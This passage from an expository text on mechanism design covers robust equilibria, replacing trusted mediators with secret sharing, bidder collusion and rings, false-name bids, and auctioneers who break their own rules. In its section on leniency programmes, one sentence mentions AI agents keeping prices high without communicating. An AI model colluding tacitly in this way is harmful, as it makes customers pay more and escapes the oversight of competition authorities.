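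For three or more participants and $k < n/2$, Gavan and Penta give conditions under which such safe mechanisms exist. In some standard economic settings, the acceptable outcomes can be as close to the intended one as the designer likes. But if participants' preferences can vary widely enough, even reasonable-looking safety requirements become impossible to meet, whatever equilibrium concept the designer uses. Chopra, Gavan and Penta (2025) extend the analysis to equilibria in which participants choose randomly among several actions.

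### Conspirators and malicious participants together

Under Eliaz's equilibrium, several honest-looking participants might still gain by deviating together. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) combined protection against such coalitions with protection against participants whose preferences the designer cannot predict. They use $t$ for the number of malicious participants, which Eliaz calls $k$, and $k$ for the size of a coalition that acts for gain.

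Let $\sigma$ be the strategies that the designer recommends.

- $\sigma$ is $k$-resilient if no coalition of up to $k$ players can deviate in a way that makes its members better off. The 2006 paper uses a strong version, in which not even one member may gain. This covers coalitions in which one player controls the others or pays them.
- $\sigma$ is $t$-immune if no group $T$ of up to $t$ players can make anybody else worse off. For every player $i$ outside $T$ and every strategy $\tau_T$ of the group, $u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \ge u_i(\sigma)$.
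- $\sigma$ is $(k,t)$-robust if it is $t$-immune and no coalition of up to $k$ can gain by deviating, whatever up to $t$ malicious players do and even if they help the coalition.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust. Resilience and immunity are independent requirements. In Halpern's bargaining example, staying at the table is $k$-resilient for every $k$ but not even 1-immune, because one person leaving ruins the result for everyone else.

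*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives an example of why robustness has to consider selfish and malicious participants together. Three pirates share 300 coins. If exactly two defect, they take 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each gets 100. Universal cooperation is 1-resilient, because a lone defector gains nothing, and 1-immune, because a lone defector harms nobody. But it is not (1,1)-robust, because if a malicious pirate defects, a selfish one can gain 50 coins by defecting too.

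Geffner and Tennenholtz use the example to show how a designer can discourage conspiracies by adding actions to a game. If a pirate can also betray a fellow conspirator and take all 300 coins, two pirates who agree to defect each have a reason to betray the other. Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can add such actions to any game with bounded payoffs, so that in any coalition whose members would all gain by deviating, at least one member has a reason to break the agreement. The added actions protect against selfish coalitions of every size, but two malicious pirates who don't care about the coins can still defect and leave the third with nothing.

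### Replacing a trusted mediator

Robust equilibria are often easy to find if the players can consult a mediator they all trust. The standard example is Byzantine agreement. A general orders an army to attack or retreat, but some of the soldiers, perhaps including the general, are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all do the same thing, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the general's order. With a mediator, the general can send the order to the mediator, who passes the same order to everyone.

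To replace the mediator, the players need a protocol for exchanging messages among themselves that produces the same actions with the same probabilities and is itself a robust equilibrium. The main tool is secret sharing. A player hides a number $s$ in a random polynomial $f$ with $f(0)=s$, and gives player 1 the value $f(1)$, player 2 the value $f(2)$, and so on. If $f$ has degree 3, any four of these values, called shares, determine it, while three reveal nothing about $s$. Players can also calculate with numbers that none of them knows. To add two secrets, for instance, each player adds its shares of the two. The players can thus jointly carry out the mediator's calculation and reveal only the result.

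The required group size depends on what else the group has available. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) answers the question almost completely. The table shows the smallest sufficient group for two conspirators and one malicious player ($k=2$, $t=1$).

| Players needed | For $k=2$, $t=1$ | What else the group needs | Quality of the replacement |
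|---|---|---|---|
| More than $3k+3t$ | 10 | Private channels between players | Exact, within a fixed number of rounds |
| More than $2k+3t$ | 8 | A punishment for cheating, and known payoffs | Exact, but with no fixed limit on the number of rounds |
| More than $2k+2t$ | 7 | Broadcast | Nearly exact |
| More than $k+3t$ | 6 | Cryptography | Nearly exact, but can take longer depending on payoffs |
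| More than $k+t$ | 4 | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Nearly exact, but can take longer depending on payoffs |

"Nearly exact" means a player can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by cheating, and the group can make $\varepsilon$ as small as it likes.

The first three numbers follow from how many false shares the group can tolerate. Three cheaters must not be able to read the secret by pooling their shares, so the polynomial needs degree 3. With ten players, at least seven of the announced shares are correct. Only one polynomial of degree 3 can fit seven of the ten shares, because two that did would agree at four or more points, and different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three. So the honest players can always find the right polynomial and ignore the false shares. With nine players, only six shares are sure to be correct, and two different polynomials could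 each fit six while agreeing at three, so the honest players might not know which is right.

With eight players, the honest ones can still detect a lie by the coalition, although they cannot always correct it. They accept a result only if seven shares fit one polynomial. A false polynomial can fit at most six shares, three from the cheats and three from the five honest players. The malicious player alone cannot block the result, because the other seven shares fit. The two conspirators could help to block it, but the others would then punish them, leaving them worse off than if they had cooperated. If everyone wants to learn the secret, for example, the others can stop talking. Because this defence relies on punishment, the group has to know its members' payoffs, but it needs fewer players to guard against a selfish member than against a malicious one.

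With seven players, the group needs a way to identify false shares. In one method, a player with share $h$ also receives a random number $y$, and each recipient of the share gets a pair $(b,c)$ with $c = bh + y$. A player who announces a different share must also guess a new $y$ that satisfies the recipient's equation, without knowing $b$ or $c$. The chance of success is tiny but not zero, so the replacement is only nearly exact. Once the false shares are discarded, the four honest players' shares are enough to recover the secret. The players also need a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone, so that a cheater cannot tell different players different things.

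With six players or fewer, the three cheats hold at least half of the shares, so the honest players cannot recover anything that is hidden from the cheats. The group must then rely on encryption that the cheats lack the computing power to break. Six players can set up the keys themselves, but four or five need a public-key infrastructure, a trusted directory that links each player to a key for checking signatures. With four players, punishment is also impossible, because it would require one player to be able to hurt the other three, which 1-immunity rules out.

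### Why the players can't know which round is the last

In smaller groups, a player may learn the secret and stop before the others learn it. If the conversation had a fixed length, the last players would learn the secret in some round, and someone who was about to learn it anyway could send false messages in that round. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern use this argument to prove that no procedure with a fixed maximum length works in general for groups of $2k+3t+1$ to $3k+3t$ players.

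The 2006 paper avoids the problem by mixing real rounds with dummy rounds. In each round, the shares encode the real secret with probability $\alpha$ and a zero otherwise, and the players find out which only after pooling them. Anyone who withholds a share in a dummy round ends the procedure and learns nothing. Suppose a player gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 0 if nobody does, and at most 2 if it learns the secret and keeps it from others. Withholding a share then yields at most $2\alpha$ on average, so a player gains nothing by it if $\alpha$ is at most 1/2. With $\alpha$ at 1/2, the procedure takes two rounds on average. If exclusive knowledge is worth 10, $\alpha$ can be at most 1/10, and the average rises to ten rounds.

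### Where the limits come from

A group with only private channels and no punishment needs more than $3k+3t$ players because of a classic result about Byzantine agreement. Without signatures, three parties cannot reach agreement if one may be a traitor. Suppose a general commands two lieutenants, Ann and Bob. The general tells Ann to attack, but Bob tells her that the general ordered a retreat. If Bob is lying, the general is loyal and Ann must attack. But the general may also be a traitor who gave the two lieutenants different orders. Ann sees the same messages in both cases, so she has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Bob has to retreat when the general orders him to retreat and Ann reports an order to attack. A treacherous general can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things. Signatures prevent this because Bob cannot forge an order from the general, which is why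 a public-key infrastructure makes such small groups possible.

Up to $3k+3t$ players can be divided into three blocks of at most $k+t$, and each block acts as one of the three parties. For $k=2$ and $t=1$, nine players form three blocks of three.

Turning this into a result about incentives takes a further step, because players in a game choose whether to be traitors. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern construct games in which players gain from being traitors if they can prevent agreement. In one of them, each player declares itself "good" or "bad". If enough good players agree on a suitable answer, they get 1 each and the bad ones get 0. If agreement fails, the good players get 0 and the bad ones get 16. With a mediator, agreement never fails and everyone does best by being good. Without one, some block can make agreement fail at least one time in six, whatever procedure the group uses. Its members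 then expect at least $16/6 \approx 2.7$ from being bad, compared with 1 from being good, so no exchange of messages can reproduce the mediator's equilibrium.

These limits concern the worst case. For groups below each threshold, there is some game in which the players cannot use the tools in question to replace the mediator. In other games, a group that small may be able to replace it.

### Slow networks, crashes and bad luck

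The table assumes that messages arrive on time. If they can take arbitrarily long, honest players can't tell whether someone is refusing to answer or just slow. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) summarises later work suggesting that, with such delays, some equilibria can't be reproduced with $4(k+t)$ players or fewer. That would raise the number of players needed in the example from 10 to 13.

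Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli themselves study a milder kind of failure, in which a computer follows the rules until it crashes and stops sending messages. Their setting is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, where messages may be late but do arrive. Standard procedures for five computers survive two crashes. But some participants may profit from a disagreement about the ledger that lets them spend the same money twice. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that a procedure for $n$ computers cannot withstand $k$ such participants and $t$ crashes if $k+2t \ge n$, unless it pays conspirators enough to betray each other. Without such payments, five computers cannot withstand two crashes and one selfish participant. They also show that any agreement procedure that withstands a given number of malicious participants can withstand the same number of selfish ones and the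 same number of crashes together.

*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Shoham, Porter and colleagues, 2009) uses the same engineering term for a different problem, in which participants attempt a task and may fail by chance. In an example where the task is worth 100 to a client, one contractor would spend 20 and succeed with probability 0.9, for an expected net value of 70. Another would spend 10 and succeed half the time, for an expected net value of 40. The client hires the first contractor and, under a VCG-style rule, pays it 60 for success but collects 40 for failure, which leaves the contractor an expected profit of 30. If the second contractor won the job by overstating its reliability, it would receive 30 for success and owe 70 for failure, an expected loss of 30 after costs, so neither contractor has a reason to exaggerate.

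The incentive works because contractors dislike losing money. The calculation allows for any probability of failure, but it assumes that no contractor wants to fail. A malicious contractor could claim to be reliable, take the job and fail on purpose. If it can pay the 70, the client is compensated, but the better contractor still loses the job. If it cannot pay, the client gets neither the work nor the money.

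### What a robust equilibrium leaves open

The thresholds determine when a group can reproduce, without a mediator, an equilibrium that it would have with one. They do not make that equilibrium robust, and Halpern notes that a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium need not exist for any values other than (1,0). In a second-price auction, for example, a malicious bidder can do just as much damage under an encrypted protocol as with an auctioneer, however many bidders there are.

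A mediator also cannot stop players from lying about what only they know. Suppose several people each hold a 0 or a 1 and want to find out whether their total is odd or even. A player who lies about its number gives everyone else the wrong answer but can still work out the right one. Abraham and colleagues therefore restrict their results on joint calculation to cases that the players could handle with a mediator, and count an answer as good enough if it would be correct after changing up to $t$ of the inputs. This standard is reasonable for a median, which one false figure among a hundred usually barely moves, but much less so for a total, which one false figure can change by any amount.

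Finally, immunity protects only the players, and only against what other players can do within the game. Abraham and colleagues suggest that rival companies could use such methods to compute statistics from their combined databases without showing each other the data. A robust procedure would keep a malicious company from spoiling the calculation for the others, but not from breaking into their computers. It also wouldn't protect people who are not players. If the companies used the same procedure to agree on a high price, it would protect their agreement from sabotage by a few members, and their customers would pay more.

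## Collusion and false identities

A guarantee that holds against any three malicious participants offers little protection if five people collude, or if one person takes part under five names. VCG is vulnerable to both collusion and false identities, even in an auction of two items.

### Two items for nothing

Bidder 1 values a pair of items at 2 but has no use for either item alone. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one item and value it at 0.5. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins both items and pays 1, the total value the other two lose by not winning.

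Suppose bidders 2 and 3 each bid 2 instead. Their bids add up to 4, so the operator gives each of them an item. Without bidder 2, the highest total the others could get is 2. With bidder 2, they still get 2, the amount bidder 3 claims. Bidder 2 therefore appears to cause the others no loss and pays nothing, and the same is true of bidder 3. Each gains 0.5, the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0, and the items produce a total value of 1 instead of 2.

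Ausubel and Milgrom give a version of the example with radio licences worth billions of dollars. They point out that it is unusual for bidders who would lose if they bid honestly to be able to profit by colluding. In a second-price auction of a single item, such bidders could not profit, because one of them would have to outbid the rightful winner and pay that winner's bid, which is more than the item is worth to any of them.

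The two conspirators have to trust each other. If bidder 2 bids 2 but bidder 3 still bids 0.5, both win, but bidder 2 pays 1.5 for an item worth 0.5. However, neither gains by breaking the agreement, since a conspirator whose partner bids 2 gets an item for free whether it bids 2 or 0.5.

If a single bidder who values each item at 0.5 and the pair at 1 replaces bidders 2 and 3, it can win under one name only by paying 2. If it instead registers under two names and bids 2 for a different item under each, it wins both and pays nothing, gaining 1 without needing a partner. The operator cannot detect the trick from the bids, because two genuine bidders who each valued one item at 2 would submit the same bids and should win.

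### Why efficient rules cannot keep coalitions honest

Changing the payments does not solve the problem of collusion. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, studied a public project that either goes ahead or does not. They had already shown that any efficient rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy gives each participant $i$ a term $h_i$, which can depend in any way on everyone else's reported values, and adds the sum of those values if the project goes ahead. VCG is one such rule. The 1979 paper proves that no rule of this form also keeps coalitions honest, even if all coalitions must be of one known size.

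Suppose a coalition of two reports $w_1$ and $w_2$ while everyone else reports 0. To leave the pair no reason to lie, their combined transfer must stay the same unless the decision changes. If $w_1$ is negative enough, the project fails whatever the partner reports. The pair then receive $h_1(w_2) + h_2(w_1)$, so $h_1$ cannot vary with $w_2$. By the same reasoning, $h_2$ cannot vary with $w_1$. But if the project goes ahead, the pair receive $w_1 + w_2$ plus the constants $h_1$ and $h_2$, so they can collect more by exaggerating. Two people who each value the project at 1 could claim 3 each and receive 4 more than if they told the truth.

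Green and Laffont note an exception when the operator knows who is working together, because it can then treat each coalition as one participant. In the two-item auction, bidders 2 and 3 would then have to pay a total of 2 to take the items from bidder 1, more than the items are worth to them.

Green and Laffont also found that small coalitions matter less in large populations. Suppose one resident would lose 3 from a project and two others would gain 1 each. If these two both claim 3, the project goes ahead and VCG charges them nothing. But if the objector's loss turns out to be 5, they each pay 2 for something worth 1. A coalition that cannot see the other reports therefore risks a loss, and in a large population its lies rarely change the decision. Green and Laffont prove that a coalition with fewer members than roughly the square root of the population, or about 100 people in a town of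 10,000, is very unlikely to gain much per member. The proof assumes that values are independent and follow a normal distribution. The result gives little protection in an auction with five bidders, or where one person can register a thousand times.

### How bidding rings hold together

A group of bidders who agree to hold down the price is called a ring. More than half of the criminal restraint-of-trade cases that the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division filed from 1982 to 1988 involved auction markets.

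In the painting auction, where three bidders have values of 10, 8 and 5, the top two can form a ring. If the bidder with value 8 stays away, the price falls from 8 to 5. That bidder has no reason to break the agreement, because they would still have to outbid an offer of 10 to win. In a first-price auction, however, the ring profits only if its top bidder bids less. If that bidder offers 5.10, the partner can break the agreement and win with 5.20.

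Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, confirm that this difference matters. A ring that can arrange payments among its members but can only recommend their bids can end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. A ring that also controls their bids can do so in both, provided members expect to gain by joining. In a first-price auction, a ring without this control sometimes needs a second member to bid just below its top bidder, so that the top bidder has no reason to bid less. Two high bids that are very close together can therefore be a sign of collusion, and Marshall and Marx describe three US Forest Service timber sales that fit this pattern.

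The ring also has to share its gains. In many prosecuted rings, only a member who won the auction paid the others. In the painting example, the winner could pay the ring 3, the difference between the second member's value and the price, which gives the winner a reason to cheat. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, show that a member can register under an extra name that the ring does not know, win under that name and keep the 3. Whether this works depends on what the auctioneer reveals. The table shows whether a ring that collects only from winners can end all competition among its members.

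| Auction | Bidder list secret | Only bidder numbers published | Names published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | No | Only if it can account for every number | Yes |
| Ascending, with active bidders hidden | No | Only if it can account for every number | Yes |
| Ascending, with active bidders shown | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, ring members can see which bidder numbers are still active. They keep bidding, up to their own values, against any number they do not recognise, so a member saves nothing by secretly bidding under a second name.

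Transparency, which governments often recommend as a protection against corruption, can thus help rings police themselves. But secrecy gives a dishonest auctioneer more room to favour a bidder. It also doesn't stop a ring that can collect payments from losers, and it has less effect on large cartels whose members deal with each other constantly. Bidders also look for ways around it. In one US spectrum auction with anonymous bidding, they identified each other by watching people enter and leave the bidding booths. In another, they used the last three digits of bids worth hundreds of millions of dollars to signal to each other.

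Some coalitions may fail because their members cannot agree on how to divide the gains. Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key, in *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions*, studied VCG sales of identical items to bidders for whom each extra item is worth no more than the last. Colluders in these auctions can always find a division that no subgroup would do better by rejecting. When a buyer uses VCG to assemble a route from links that different sellers own, sometimes no such division exists. This can happen even when the colluders know each other's values and can make binding agreements, as Bachrach and colleagues assume.

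### Using distrust inside a coalition

Three timber companies rigged a US government sale in March 1985. They agreed that one of them, Astoria Plywood, would win and share the timber with the others. Astoria won but never shared the timber, and the head of one of the other companies became the government's main witness.

Competition authorities encourage such betrayals through leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for the first cartel member to confess. An authority can then learn of a secret agreement it has not observed by making one member willing to reveal it. Geffner and Tennenholtz's extra option for pirates to betray each other works similarly. But leniency requires a penalty that members fear and an agreement they can confess to. There may be no such agreement when, for example, AI agents keep prices high without communicating. Authorities also cannot tell from the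 number of confessions how many cartels remain hidden.

Colluders may also distrust each other because they do not know one another's costs or values, and each may lie about its own to get a larger share. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort added this problem to mechanism design theory in papers published in 1997 and 2000. In their models of two participants, a designer can prevent collusion without accepting a worse outcome if the participants' costs or values are statistically independent, but not if they are correlated.

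*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) generalises the approach and illustrates it with a buyer who needs one job done. Two suppliers each have a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder does the job and is paid the higher bid, which averages 2/3. But if the suppliers collude, the one with the higher cost can bid 1, and the buyer pays 1.

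In Che and Kim's alternative, the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the supplier with the *higher* bid, who then pays the lower bidder its bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost $\theta$ bids $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\theta$. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier does the job for 0.6 and makes a profit of 0.3, and the other keeps about 0.07. The suppliers' combined profit is always 2/3 minus the cost of the job. They can't increase it by colluding, because the cheaper supplier already does the job.

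Distrust among colluding bidders becomes important when the designer's preferred outcome is not the efficient one, as with a seller who sets a high minimum price and sometimes fails to sell. The bidders could then share a larger total by arranging more sales, but they would need honest information from each other, and getting it costs money. Che and Kim design the payments so that the coalition cannot afford this, much as a buyer and a seller cannot complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. With three or more participants, the method usually also works when types are correlated. It can also handle coalitions of only some participants, if the designer can identify two members and protect the honest participants' incentives.

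These results assume that participants care only about their average gain, and that they collude only after agreeing to take part. Both assumptions matter in the example. If the costs are 0.6 and 0.9, the supplier with the higher cost receives 2/3 but has to pay out 0.7, so a supplier who cannot risk a loss might refuse to join. If the suppliers could compare costs before joining, they would both stay away whenever the lower cost was above 2/3. This happens one time in nine, and the buyer would then get nothing.

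Designers can instead accept that some participants will collude. In *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions*, Chen, Micali and Valiant note that colluders have always existed despite prosecution, and ask what a designer can still achieve. Jing Chen and Silvio Micali have also proposed letting participants report whom they are colluding with. In the painting auction, the bidders with values of 10 and 8 could declare that they are acting together, and the operator would treat them as one bidder and charge 5. They would save as much as if they had hidden their collusion, and the painting would still go to the person who values it most.

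This requires a seller who will accept the lower price and a legal system that does not punish the declaration. Treating declared groups as one bidder would not be enough in the two-item auction, because bidders 2 and 3 gain a total of 1 if they hide their agreement and nothing if they declare it.

### One bidder under several names

A person who bids under several names is like a coalition whose members trust each other completely, so designs that rely on distrust among colluders don't work against them. Getting another e-mail address is also much easier than recruiting an accomplice. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if bidding honestly under a single name is a dominant strategy even for someone who could use several. In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on packages of items.

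VCG fails this test even when the bidder would win honestly. Suppose a bidder values two items at 7 each, and a rival values only the pair, at 12. The bidder wins both items and pays 12 under one name, but pays only 10 by bidding 7 for one item under each of two names, since each name pays 12 − 7 = 5.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no combinatorial auction can be both false-name-proof and always efficient. Their definition of false-name-proof includes individual rationality, so honest bidders never pay more than they bid. We can follow the proof using bidder 1 from earlier, who values the pair at 2.

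1. Suppose two other people want one item each and value it at 1.8. Efficiency requires that they win. Either of them would still win after lowering its bid to just over 0.2, because the two bids would still add up to more than 2. Neither can therefore pay more than about 0.2, or it would bid less.
2. Now suppose that one person values each item at 1.8 and the pair at 3.6. This person could pose as the two people in step 1 and pay about 0.4 in total. To remove the temptation, the auction must charge no more than that for the pair under a single name.
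3. Finally, suppose that one person values each item at 0.5 and the pair at 1. Bidder 1 should win. But this person can claim the values from step 2, get both items for about 0.4 and gain 0.6. So honesty is not a dominant strategy after all.

The argument uses no VCG formula, so it applies to other payment rules too. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo (2014) prove a similar impossibility for most group decisions with payments in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*. They also show that rules can be both efficient and resistant to false names if they are allowed to leave honest participants worse off than if they had stayed out. This might be acceptable where people have to take part anyway, as when open-source developers must live with the group's decision about a new feature. It would not work for an auction that has to attract bidders.

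### When extra names do not help

Under VCG, whether extra names pay off depends on how much value each bidder adds. Let $U(Y)$ be the highest total value that a set of bidders $Y$ can get from the items. If someone splits a bid between names 1 and 2 while the others are $Y$, the combined payment under two names minus the payment under one name is

$$U(Y \cup \{1\}) + U(Y \cup \{2\}) - U(Y) - U(Y \cup \{1,2\}).$$

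In the two-item example this is $2 + 2 - 2 - 4 = -2$. Adding the first name does not raise the total value, because its claim of 2 for one item is no higher than bidder 1's claim of 2 for the pair. Adding the second name raises the total by 2. A single bidder who claimed 4 for the pair would pay 2, but a bidder who claimed 2 under each of two names would pay nothing.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is false-name-proof if a newcomer always adds at least as much value to a group of bidders as to any larger group that contains it. This condition must hold for reported values as well as real ones.

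Ausubel and Milgrom trace the condition to individual bidders' preferences. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one never makes the bidder want less of another. Bidder 1's items are not substitutes, because if one becomes too expensive, the other is useless. Suppose there is one item of each kind and the possible bidders include everyone who values a package at the sum of its parts. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that VCG is then safe from false names exactly when the items are substitutes for every possible bidder. The same condition determines whether losing bidders can profit by colluding. For example, if bidder 1 valued each item separately at 1, bidders 2 and 3 would each have to pay 1 for an item worth 0.5 to them.

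However, package bidding is most useful when items are worth more together. The condition also doesn't stop *winning* bidders from colluding. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values two items at 10 and 9, another values them at 9 and 10, and both value the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each wins its favourite item and pays 8. If each bids only on its favourite, they win the same items and pay nothing.

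Conversely, a rule can resist collusion but not false names. Suppose a seller offers an item at a fixed price and draws the winner at random from those willing to pay it. A group cannot raise one member's chance of winning without lowering another's, but one person can raise their own chance by entering the draw under many names.

### What protection costs

In *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) studied how much value an auction must lose to be false-name-proof. They considered auctions that do not use chance, treat all items alike, and satisfy a technical condition that they say every known false-name-proof auction satisfies. With $m$ items, a false-name-proof auction of this kind cannot guarantee more than $2/(m+1)$ of the highest possible value, which is two thirds for two items and a fifth for nine.

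Suppose two items are for sale. Bidder 1 values the pair at 2, bidder 2 values one item at just under 2, and bidder 3 values the other at just under 1. The best outcome gives the items to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of almost 3. But in a false-name-proof auction that guarantees any fraction of the best total, bidder 1 must win. If a bid of just under 1 could win, that item's price would be at most the bid, and since the rules treat the items alike, a bidder could get the other item for a similar price. Someone who wanted only one item, valued it at just under 2 and would have lost alone could then bid for the other item under a false name, win both for less than the one item is worth to them, and make a profit.

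Selling all $m$ items as one bundle in a second-price auction is false-name-proof and guarantees $1/m$ of the highest possible total value. Iwasaki and colleagues also give a rule that guarantees $2/(m+1)$ when each bidder wants only one particular package.

An operator might prefer to keep VCG and tolerate some false names. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that honest bidding is only a means to an efficient outcome. They suppose that an item never adds more than $\alpha$ times as much value to a larger package as to a smaller one inside it. They prove that any Nash equilibrium of VCG then achieves at least

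$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

of the highest possible value, even if everyone uses false names. With 20 items and $\alpha = 2$, VCG guarantees a third, while a false-name-proof auction of the kind that Iwasaki and colleagues studied can guarantee less than a tenth.

This is a good argument for VCG where packages add only moderate value, which Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta say is common in practice. The theorem does not cover the two-item example, where either item alone is worth nothing to bidder 1 but adds 2 when bidder 1 already has the other, so no finite $\alpha$ is large enough. It also assumes that bids obey the same limit and that bidders never risk a loss. A second theorem drops these assumptions for a bidder who uses false names, but allows only one such bidder. Both theorems concern equilibria, so they don't limit the damage from a malicious bidder who is willing to lose money. They also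 protect only total value, not the seller's revenue.

### Checking identities and charging for them

False names are a problem outside auctions too. In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur gave the name "Sybil attack" to the use of many identities to gain influence over a network. He argued that networks cannot realistically prevent it without a central authority to certify identities. False names also weaken the thresholds for replacing a mediator, which limit how many players can cheat. Ten players may be enough to withstand three cheats, but one cheat who joins under four names would exceed that limit.

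One remedy is to charge for each identity. In the two-item auction, a bidder with two names gains 1, so a fee of just over 0.5 per name makes the attack unprofitable. But the operator does not know which names are false, so it has to charge everyone, which also keeps out honest bidders who expect to gain less than 0.5. The fee has to rise with the value of the items, and it does not deter someone who will pay to do harm.

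The alternative is to verify who is behind each name. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta mention a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to check only some of the participants. In the two-item auction, for instance, the operator could check only the two winners and, if they were the same person, charge them as one bidder, who would then pay 2 for items worth 1. Conitzer and Makoto Yokoo have argued for combining such measures with changes to the mechanism, because online services that want many users are reluctant to burden them with checks.

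However, verifying identities can also help bidding rings. Marshall and Marx's method of disrupting rings works only because members can secretly register under a second name. If the operator prevents this, ring members can trust each other more. The best policy therefore depends on what is for sale. In a second-price auction of a single item, a bidder acting alone gains nothing from extra names, so the operator can check identities loosely and let false names undermine rings. When items are worth more together than separately, false names are dangerous and the case for checking is much stronger.

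Even a perfect identity check can establish only that two names belong to different people, not that those people are acting independently. Russian auctions of oil and gas leases required at least two registered bidders. Marshall and Marx report that many auctions with exactly two ended after a single bid, and that many of the bidders in them never won a lease. The real bidder often seems to have registered twice or arranged for somebody else to register. A bidder who has to recruit a real person is colluding, and the accomplice may want a share of the gains or go to the authorities.

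## Operators who break their own rules

Like bidders, sellers can use false names, or they can invent a bid. In the second-price painting auction with bids of 10, 8 and 5, the winner should pay 8. If the bids are secret, the auctioneer can claim that somebody else bid 9.99 and charge that instead. The winner sees only that they won and paid 9.99, just as they would have if a rival had really bid that amount, and the losers learn only that they lost.

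Some auctioneers do break their own rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. Online advertising auctioneers have raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out imaginary bids, known as chandelier bids.

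### What an operator can hide

Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who announces the rules and then talks to each bidder privately. Each bidder knows only what the auctioneer told them, whether they won and what they paid. The auctioneer can break the rules *safely* if, for every bidder, some set of honest bids from the others would have led to the same observations under the announced rules. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer expects to earn at least as much by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

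The definition also covers operators who are not sellers. An agent who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10% commission can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference, and neither side can tell. Publishing all messages would remove the problem, but it would also help bidding rings police their members.

### Static, strategy-proof or credible

Akbarpour and Li ask which single-item auctions are both credible and optimal (bringing the seller the highest possible expected revenue). They assume that only the winner pays, and that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same "regular" distribution, a technical condition that the uniform distribution meets. Under these assumptions, an optimal auction can have at most two of three properties: static (each bidder acts once, knowing nothing about what the others have done), strategy-proof (honest bidding is a dominant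 strategy) and credible.

The second-price auction with a suitable minimum price, or reserve, is static and strategy-proof but not credible. This conflict is general, because the winner's payment in a strategy-proof auction can depend only on the other bids. In a static auction, the auctioneer sees those bids before naming the price, but the winner does not see them. Fixed offers avoid the problem but are not optimal. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best fixed-offer plan is to ask one bidder for 0.625 and, if that bidder refuses, ask the other for 0.5. This brings in 0.39 on average, compared with 0.42 for a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5.

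The first-price auction is static and credible. Bidders know they will pay exactly their bid if they win, so the auctioneer can't charge them more, and it earns the most by selling to the highest bidder, as the rules require. However, bidders have to guess how far below their value to bid.

The ascending auction is strategy-proof, because bidders do best by staying in until the price reaches their value. It is also credible, even when it is run by telephone. Suppose one of the two bidders above drops out at 0.6. The auctioneer then knows only that the other's value is between 0.6 and 1. Ending the auction there earns 0.6. If the auctioneer pretends that the rival is still bidding and pushes the price to 0.7, the remaining bidder will pay it three times in four, which earns only 0.525 on average. If the remaining bidder had submitted a sealed bid of 0.9 instead, the auctioneer could safely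 have charged 0.89.

The ascending auction works because the auctioneer never learns how much more the winner would have paid. Designers therefore can't safely rely on the revelation principle when the operator might break the rules, because an operator who has everyone's reported types can exploit that information.

An ascending auction can take many rounds, however, and an advertising auction has to finish before a web page loads. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that major advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions because customers wanted to trust the result.

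Even the first-price auction is credible only if bidders know what the reserve should be. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers a seller whose own cost is private. In its example, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a reserve of 1, and one with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 tells the first bidder that the reserve is 1, and that bidder bids 5/3. The seller can then tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bid, so the seller receives 1.83 on average instead of 1.67. Bidders who expect this will bid less from the start, so the seller is worse off for being unable to make a binding promise. The paper proves that no static auction is both optimal and credible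 in this setting. The ascending auction is still both, and so is the first-price auction if the seller announces the reserve publicly.

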